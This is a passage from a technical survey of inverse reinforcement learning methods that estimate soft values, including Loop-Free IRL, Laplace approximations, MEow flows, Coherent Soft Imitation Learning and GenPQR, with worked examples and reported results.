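| Series with n = 8 | −4.07 |
| Series with n = 4 | −3.98 |
| Squared error (n = 2) | −4.17 |
| 63.2% quantile | −1.69 |

Raising n from 4 to 8 moves the fitted value slightly further from the soft value, so a higher order is not always better. The quantile looks reasonable here, but in ten dimensions it is about −37, while the soft value is −13.8. A quantile also doesn't change if the best tenth of actions become much better. This is a serious defect for reward learning, where the derivative of V must be the average of ∇Q under the Boltzmann policy.

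Both methods make policy learning more reliable. On five simulated control tasks with α = 0.1, the average score was 39 for Extreme Q-learning and 648 for the series with n = 8. At α = 5, the scores were 639 and 675. Gao and colleagues' method averaged 85.6 on locomotion tasks with one setting for every dataset. Extreme Q-learning averaged 73.6 with a single setting and 83.7 when they tuned it for each dataset. Their method took about 1.6 times as long to train. It also includes two other changes to the value updates, and removing either one lowered its scores. Neither comparison measures the accuracy of V, and a biased value can still rank actions well enough to produce a good policy.

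*Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the exponential loss follows from penalising a policy's KL divergence from the data, and proposes alternatives based on other divergences. With a chi-squared penalty, for example, an action's weight relative to the reference grows linearly with its value instead of exponentially. This is a reasonable choice for training a policy, but a reward learner that used it would no longer be fitting the maximum-entropy model of the expert.

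### Loop-Free IRL

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use Gumbel regression to learn rewards without alternating between a reward and a policy. Their method starts with a diffusion policy, a generative model that turns random noise into expert-like actions by removing the noise in small steps. Training it provides an estimate of the expert's score, ∇_a log π(a|s), the direction in which the density of actions rises fastest. Under the maximum-entropy model with a uniform reference,

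∇_a Q(s,a) = α ∇_a log π(a|s).

V(s) does not depend on the action, so it disappears from the derivative. The method then trains each component once:

1. Train Q so that its action gradient matches the score near demonstrated actions.
2. Freeze Q and fit V by Gumbel regression, with data from the reference policy μ.
3. Learn an offset b(s), add it to Q, and fit V again.
4. Train a reward network on the targets Q(s,a) − γV(s′), after clipping and rescaling them.

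Matching gradients fixes the shape of Q only where there is supervision. Chen and colleagues prove that Q is correct up to a function of the state, but only on a connected neighbourhood of the sampled actions. If the expert's actions form two separate clusters, Q can be off by a different constant in each. If the expert chooses both equally often, an error of 3α in their relative height would give one cluster 95% of the probability. The regression for V would not correct this error, because it treats Q as fixed. With a uniform μ, it also averages over actions far from any demonstration, where the first step does not constrain Q.

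The second term in the first step requires the Q of a demonstrated action to exceed that of nearby perturbed actions by a margin. This is hard to reconcile with a Boltzmann expert, who often takes actions slightly worse than nearby ones. The results also depend heavily on the size of the margin. In the smallest maze, success was 0.98 with a margin of 1, but 0.57 with a margin of 0.5 and 0.61 with a margin of 2.

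The offset network looks for the b that makes the implied rewards small. It minimises the average square of

Q(s,a) + b(s) − γ(V(s′) + b(s′)),

together with a penalty on b² and a term that pushes Q + b to zero in absorbing states, where an episode has ended. The offset adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward, which is potential-based shaping. Demonstrations alone therefore cannot determine it. The method selects a small reward from among many that explain the same behaviour, and this works best if the true rewards are mostly near zero.

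Chen and colleagues say the second fit of V is needed for consistency with the adjusted Q. But b(s) is the same for every action, so

α log E_μ[exp((Q + b)/α)] = b + α log E_μ[exp(Q/α)].

The new soft value is exactly the old one plus b(s), and the offset step already uses this sum. A second fit may average out some noise, or Q + b may be easier to fit. The second fit may also introduce a new error that the offset was not trained to correct. Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison, so adding b to the first V is the simpler choice.

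### Results on six tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a task of pushing a T-shaped block and a task of turning a pen with a robot hand. The number of demonstrations ranged from 19 in the kitchen to 2,000 in the mazes, but within each task it was the same for every method. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the learned and true rewards on the same states and actions. The running times include training the diffusion policy.

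| Task | Loop-Free IRL | Maximum-likelihood IRL | Adversarial IRL | IQ-Learn | Hours, Loop-Free IRL | Hours, fastest other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| Medium maze | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.07 | 2.65 |
| Large maze | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 1.80 | 3.05 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 1.87 | 3.33 |
| Block pushing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
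| Pen turning | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.71 | 3.79 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.25 | 2.63 |

Loop-Free IRL had the highest correlation of the nine methods tested on five of the six tasks. The exception was block pushing, where an adversarial method with a diffusion model as its discriminator reached 0.83. Loop-Free IRL was also 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as its fastest competitor. Chen and colleagues attribute this speed-up to training each component once, so it is not evidence that Gumbel regression is a faster way to estimate V.

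A high correlation does not guarantee a useful reward. In the large maze the correlation was 0.84, but a policy trained on the reward succeeded only 31% of the time. Shaping can also change the correlation without changing the best behaviour, so methods may differ in correlation partly because they select different but equivalent rewards.

Removing the offset lowered performance on every task in the ablation. With exact soft values and no clipping, the offset would not change the optimal behaviour, so its benefit probably comes from easier policy training, better treatment of episode endings and fewer clipped rewards. Performance also fell when Chen and colleagues used half or a quarter of the demonstrations, though they describe the results as still competitive. This drop is expected, since the method learns Q near demonstrated actions.

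A uniform reference μ gave a higher return than a Gaussian one on two of three locomotion tasks and a lower return on the third. Changing μ also changes the entropy term and therefore what the learned reward means.

These experiments compare whole pipelines. Loop-Free IRL differs from its competitors in its diffusion policy, margin term, offset and training order, so the results do not show whether its estimate of V caused the gain in correlation. A direct test would freeze the learned Q and replace only the regression with a plug-in estimate or numerical integration. Four of the six tasks, the maze and block-pushing ones, have two-dimensional actions, so a grid could give nearly exact soft values for them.

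## Models whose action integral is known or not needed

Regression and sampling both let Q take any shape and then estimate the integral of exp(Q/α). Other methods choose a form for Q that gives this integral a formula, or approximate Q by such a form near its peak. Others learn the expert's action density directly. A density already integrates to one, so α times its logarithm gives Q − V without computing an integral.

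### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces Q by the quadratic that matches its height and curvature at the best action a\*. The exponential of this quadratic is an unnormalised Gaussian, which gives

V(s) ≈ Q(s,a\*) + (αd/2) log 2πα − (α/2) log det(−∇²Q(s,a\*)).

Here d is the number of action dimensions and ∇²Q is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the action. The last term lowers V when the peak is sharp, because a sharp peak covers less volume.

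In the running example, Q(a\*) is 0 and the Hessian is −1, so at α = 1 the formula gives ½ log 2π ≈ 0.919. This is exact because Q is quadratic. For other shapes, the error depends on the temperature. If Q(a) = −a²/2 − a⁴/100, the formula is too high by about 0.03 at α = 1 but only 0.0003 at α = 0.1, because at low temperatures almost all the integral comes from actions near the peak. Uniform sampling gets much worse as the temperature falls, so the two methods complement each other.

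In the problem with equal peaks at 5 and −5, the formula also gives 0.919, while V is 1.612. It leaves out the α log 2 that a second equal, distant peak adds to V. The remedy is to search for a\* from many starting actions, compute a Laplace value V_k at each distinct peak, and combine these values as α log Σ exp(V_k/α). This works if the peaks are well separated and the search finds them all.

The formula requires Q to have a smooth peak inside the action limits. If Q is still rising at a limit, part of the fitted Gaussian lies outside the allowed actions. A network with ReLU activations is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists and the log determinant is undefined. A smooth activation function avoids this. The computation is small even with many action dimensions. For the seven-joint arm, it takes one optimisation and a 7 × 7 matrix per state. The method uses only Q,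 so it requires nothing specific of the demonstrations.

### Expanding around the demonstrated actions

The Laplace formula requires a search for a\* in every state, and a Q-function that already includes later soft values. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid both. They assume deterministic dynamics and a fixed horizon, and treat all the actions in a demonstration as one long vector with D entries. They then expand the total reward around the demonstrated actions instead of the best ones. With g for the gradient of the total reward, H for its Hessian and α = 1, the log-likelihood of a demonstration is approximately

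½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (D/2) log 2π.

The reward of the demonstration appears in both the numerator and the partition function, so it cancels. Near a peak, H is negative definite, so the first term is negative unless g is zero. This term penalises reward functions under which the expert could have earned more by changing the actions slightly. The second term favours reward functions under which small changes would have reduced the reward sharply.

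For the one-step reward −θa²/2, the gradient g is −θa and the Hessian H is −θ. The formula gives −θa²/2 + ½ log θ − ½ log 2π, which is the exact log-likelihood, so the learner recovers the correct θ.

The method assumes that each demonstration lies near a local peak of the total reward, which need not be the highest peak. For example, a driver may take every turn well but still choose a slow route. Levine and Koltun tested the method on a planar navigation task where the demonstrations were only locally optimal. It converged to the correct policy, while two earlier methods did not, no matter how many demonstrations they received.

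The drawback is that the method learns nothing from the expert's choice of peak. Suppose the left peak in the two-peak problem has an adjustable height h. Changing h does not affect the gradient or curvature near that peak, so the approximate likelihood does not depend on h, whether 10% or 90% of the demonstrations lie there. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method cannot exploit global optimality when it is present.

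The log-likelihood is also undefined when Q curves upwards at a demonstration, which happens in the two-peak problem for actions within about 0.46 of zero. The algorithm initially adds an artificial reward term with zero gradient and a Hessian of −I at every demonstration. It doubles the weight of this term until every Hessian is negative definite, then gradually reduces the weight to zero during training.

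Solving for H⁻¹g takes time proportional to D³. Linearising the dynamics makes the time proportional to the number of steps, which is practical for long demonstrations. On a simulated arm, adding joints did not noticeably worsen the learned reward, while a grid-based maximum-entropy method became intractable beyond two joints. In a driving simulator, the method learned three driving styles from 13-second human demonstrations. The average speed under the learned reward closely matched held-out human driving for the aggressive style (158.1 against 158.2 km/h) but was lower for the tailgating style (97.5 against 115.3 km/h).

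Expanding around demonstrations therefore suits problems with high-dimensional actions, smooth rewards and careful demonstrations, especially if people can demonstrate good local control but not the best overall plan. It is a poor choice when the dynamics are very random or when the relative worth of alternatives far from the demonstrations matters.

Muench and colleagues extend the method to two agents with different rewards, each treating the other as a random part of its environment. With a quadratic approximation to the reward and linear dynamics, each Q-function, computed backwards from the last step, is quadratic in the agent's own action. The soft value then has a closed form and the policy is Gaussian. Gradients can pass through these formulas to the reward parameters, so the learner does not have to solve a deep reinforcement learning problem after each reward update.

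### Q-functions built to have a known integral

A network can also be quadratic in the action by design, while depending on the state in any way. It outputs a height b(s), a preferred action m(s) and a positive definite matrix P(s), which define

Q(s,a) = b(s) − ½ (a − m(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − m(s)).

For unbounded actions, the Laplace formula is then exact, with b(s) as the height and P(s) as the negative Hessian. The quadratic model works in many dimensions but allows only one symmetric peak per state. Summing the exponentials of several quadratics, exp(Q/α) = Σ exp(Q_k/α), allows more peaks, and the integral is still known. The two-peak problem has exactly this form.

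Chao, Feng and colleagues (2024) use a more flexible model, MEow, in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow*. It starts from a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns an action into a latent vector z with a simple density p_z, such as a standard normal. The density of the action is p_z(z) times the absolute Jacobian determinant of each layer, which measures how much that layer scales volume.

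MEow assigns these factors to Q and V according to the type of layer:

Q(s,a) = α log [ p_z(z) × determinants of the non-linear layers ]

V(s) = −α log [ determinants of the linear layers ]

A linear layer scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so its determinant cannot depend on the action. It can depend on the state, because another network sets the layer's weights. The flow's density can therefore be written as exp(Q/α) exp(−V/α), where only the first factor depends on the action a. Since the density integrates to one, ∫ exp(Q/α) da = exp(V/α), which is the definition of the soft value. This identity holds throughout training, even when Q is far from solving the Bellman equation.

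For example, with α = 1 and a single linear layer z = a, we get Q(a) = −a²/2 − 0.919 and V = 0. To match the running example, we must add 0.919 to both. MEow learns such a shift b(s) with a separate network.

Without the learned shift, returns barely rose on five simulated control tasks. Chao and colleagues attribute the failure to 32-bit arithmetic. The product of the linear determinants is exp(−V/α), which falls below the normal range of 32-bit numbers once V/α passes about 87. At α = 0.25, the setting for two of the tasks, that happens at a soft value V of only about 22. Chao and colleagues give the limit on V/α as 38, but that is the exponent in base ten.

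The shift may also be needed because of the choice of layers. The main experiments use additive coupling layers, which add a function of some coordinates to the others and have a Jacobian determinant of 1. Without a shift, the largest Q in every state is then −(αd/2) log 2π, so the model cannot represent the best action in one state as worth more than the best action in another. Higher numerical precision would not remove this limitation.

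These layers also allow only one peak per state. When every determinant is constant in the action, Q is highest where p_z is highest, and an invertible map sends exactly one action there. This makes the best action easy to compute, but it means these layers cannot fit the two-peak problem. Chao and colleagues show a flow learning several peaks, using a different type of layer and a one-dimensional action. Such layers are a better choice when several peaks are expected, but they lack the easy formula for the best action.

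### What the exact value changed in practice

Chao and colleagues compared MEow's exact V with sampled estimates in a two-dimensional navigation problem with four goals. At the starting state, they computed the plug-in estimate and the average of Q − α log π from M sampled actions. The errors of both fell only slowly as M grew. These errors depend on the sampling policy as well as the estimators. The average converges to the policy bound, so its error may not vanish however large M is.

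Chao and colleagues found that MEow performed about as well as soft actor-critic on the five standard control tasks, and better on the two with the most action dimensions, Ant and Humanoid. It also did better on six robotic tasks in another simulator. Training took about 2.3 times as long, and the best rate for updating the delayed network varied between tasks.

These gains may come more from removing the separate policy update than from computing the soft value exactly. When Chao and colleagues kept a Gaussian policy and changed only the Q-function, from an ordinary network with a sampled soft value to a flow with an exact one, neither version was clearly better. Using one flow for both the policy and Q did better than training two separate flows.

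All these experiments used known rewards. In reward learning, MEow could replace soft actor-critic inside a method such as ML-IRL. Its policy would always be the Boltzmann policy of its current Q, although Q would still have to track the changing reward. This option suits continuous actions with a moderate number of dimensions when the learner has a simulator or many recorded transitions.

We can also fit a flow directly to the demonstrations. This determines Q − V but not the shift b(s), which sets how much one state is worth relative to another.

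### Starting from the expert's density

Any policy with a computable density gives Q − V in the same way. If the expert follows the Boltzmann policy, then

α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

The soft advantage, Q − V, equals α log π(a|s). It is also the true reward plus potential-based shaping, so α log π(a|s) is itself a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. Under this reward the soft value is zero in every state, because π integrates to one. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by maximum likelihood, is therefore enough to produce a reward without computing a partition function.

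However, the density model must be able to match the shape of the expert's action distribution. In the two-peak problem, the best-fitting Gaussian has its highest log-density at 0, an action the expert almost never takes. A mixture or a flow avoids this error. If the cloned policy is a diffusion model, whose density is harder to compute, the score-matching approach of Loop-Free IRL is an alternative.

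Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, use the log-density to improve a cloned policy:

1. Fit a policy π to the demonstrations.
2. Fix the reward as α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)), where p is uniform over the allowed actions.
3. Train a Q-function for this reward on the demonstrations.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning at a lower temperature β.

The lower temperature is necessary because the cloned policy is already optimal for this reward at temperature α. Reinforcement learning helps because a cloned policy's small errors lead it into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger errors. The reward encourages the agent to return to states that the demonstrations cover.

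This works only if the density is reasonable away from the data. In unfamiliar states, ordinary policy networks often put nearly all their probability at the action limits, which would give those actions an unjustified high reward. Watson and colleagues use a wide final layer with periodic activations, which makes the policy return to a broad distribution in unfamiliar states, so the reward there is close to zero. This is an assumption built into the network, since the demonstrations contain no information about those states.

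Several parts of the theory needed changes in practice. In principle the log ratio is also the Q-function, but it was not flexible enough for further training, so the algorithm uses a separate network for the Q-function. Keeping the uniform distribution as the reference during step 4 made policies diverge, and a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy prevented this. In tasks that end on success, positive rewards encouraged the agent to delay finishing. Subtracting an upper bound from the rewards makes them all negative, but this changes the incentives when episodes can vary in length.

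The method matched or exceeded behavioural cloning on tasks with a 27-dimensional robot hand, where adversarial-style methods struggled. In a small discrete test, Watson and colleagues added a disturbance to the dynamics after training. Their method scored 0.044, compared with 0.052 for the expert and 0.002 for both cloning and IQ-Learn. No method solved the locomotion tasks when learning from fixed datasets with few demonstrations.

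*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, on tasks with seven-dimensional actions. The method clones a much smaller policy, derives the reward from that policy's density, and averages the smaller policy's actions with those of pi-0.5. Success at threading rose from 14% to 92%, and success rates reached at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks. The method made no significant progress on the sixth, a long assembly task. A real arm learned to push a cube along a track almost perfectly in about 28 minutes of interaction. Training pi-0.5 on as many additional demonstration steps gave about 50% success.

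These results measure behaviour and do not show that the learned reward matches the expert's. Scherer and colleagues warn that the method weakens when there are too few demonstrations to clone a good policy, and that it reinforces flaws in the demonstrations, such as hesitation. The method suits problems with high-dimensional actions, good demonstrations and a robot or simulator for further practice. Both papers use policies that are Gaussian before the actions are squashed into their limits, so an action distribution with several distinct peaks would require a different density model.

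### Fixing the reward with one more condition

The log-density is enough to compare policies under the original dynamics and discount factor, because shaping changes the value of every policy in a given state by the same amount. Predicting behaviour under new dynamics requires more than the log-density, because the shaping term γE[V(s′)] − V(s) depends on the old transition probabilities and no longer cancels when they change.

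*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) recovers one specific reward by adding a condition. The user chooses a reference distribution over actions μ(·|s) and a function g(s), and requires the average reward under μ in state s to equal g(s). An earlier method, DeepPQR, uses the special case in which one action, such as doing nothing, has a known reward. The general method, GenPQR, has three steps, given here for α = 1:

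1. Estimate log π(a|s).
2. Solve F(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[F(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from μ.
3. Set r(s,a) = F(s,a) − E_μ[F(s,·)] + g(s).

F is an ordinary Q-function for the fixed policy μ with reward log π − g. Its equation is linear, and repeated regression can solve it. The soft value of the recovered reward is V(s) = −E_μ[F(s,·)]. Since this is an expectation under μ, we can estimate it by averaging F over Monte Carlo samples from μ, without the bias that comes from taking a logarithm.

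In the one-step running example, log π(a) is −a²/2 − 0.919. If μ is uniform on [−1,1], the true reward averages −1/6 under μ. Setting g = −1/6 therefore makes step 3 return the correct reward, −a²/2, and the correct value, V = 0.919. If the user sets g = 0 instead, the reward and V are both too high by 1/6. In longer problems, a wrong g adds a shaping term to the reward, which is harmless in the original environment but can be misleading in a new one. The user therefore needs knowledge from outside the demonstrations to set the condition.

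The continuous-action version replaces classification with density estimation, and sums with integrals over μ, computed numerically or by sampling. Its theorem assumes a finite reference measure on the actions, such as ordinary volume on a bounded box, and a bounded log-density. It also assumes that μ has a density, so μ cannot put all its weight on a single action. The experiments use only discrete actions.

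In those experiments, one action had a known reward of zero, so the extra condition was correct. With 1,000 trajectories and the same estimated policy, the log-density alone had a correlation of 0.37 with the true reward, while GenPQR reached 0.72. Using behavioural cloning to get a better policy estimate raised GenPQR's correlation to 0.81. With 40 actions, GenPQR's mean squared error stayed below 0.5, while DeepPQR's rose above 4 because few of its transitions contained the known action.

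The main weakness is that log π becomes very negative where the density is near zero, so small errors in the density cause large errors in the reward. If the expert follows N(0,1) but the fitted standard deviation is 0.9, the KL divergence is only 0.012, yet the reward of a = 4 relative to a = 0 becomes −9.9 instead of −8. Clipping small densities prevents extreme values but gives every action below the threshold the same log-density. In the paper's error bound for discrete actions, the policy-estimation term grows as one over the square root of the smallest action probability, so nearly deterministic experts are the hardest case.

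Concentrating the reference distribution μ on the expert's actions often reduces the damage. The cloned policy is a natural choice for μ if the average reward in each state can be estimated from separate data. GenPQR can handle action distributions with several peaks if its density model can, and it needs only recorded transitions, not a simulator. It suits experts who vary their actions enough to cover the relevant range. This coverage is hard to get in high dimensions because most of the action space contains no demonstrations, so the estimated density there depends mainly on how the model extrapolates.
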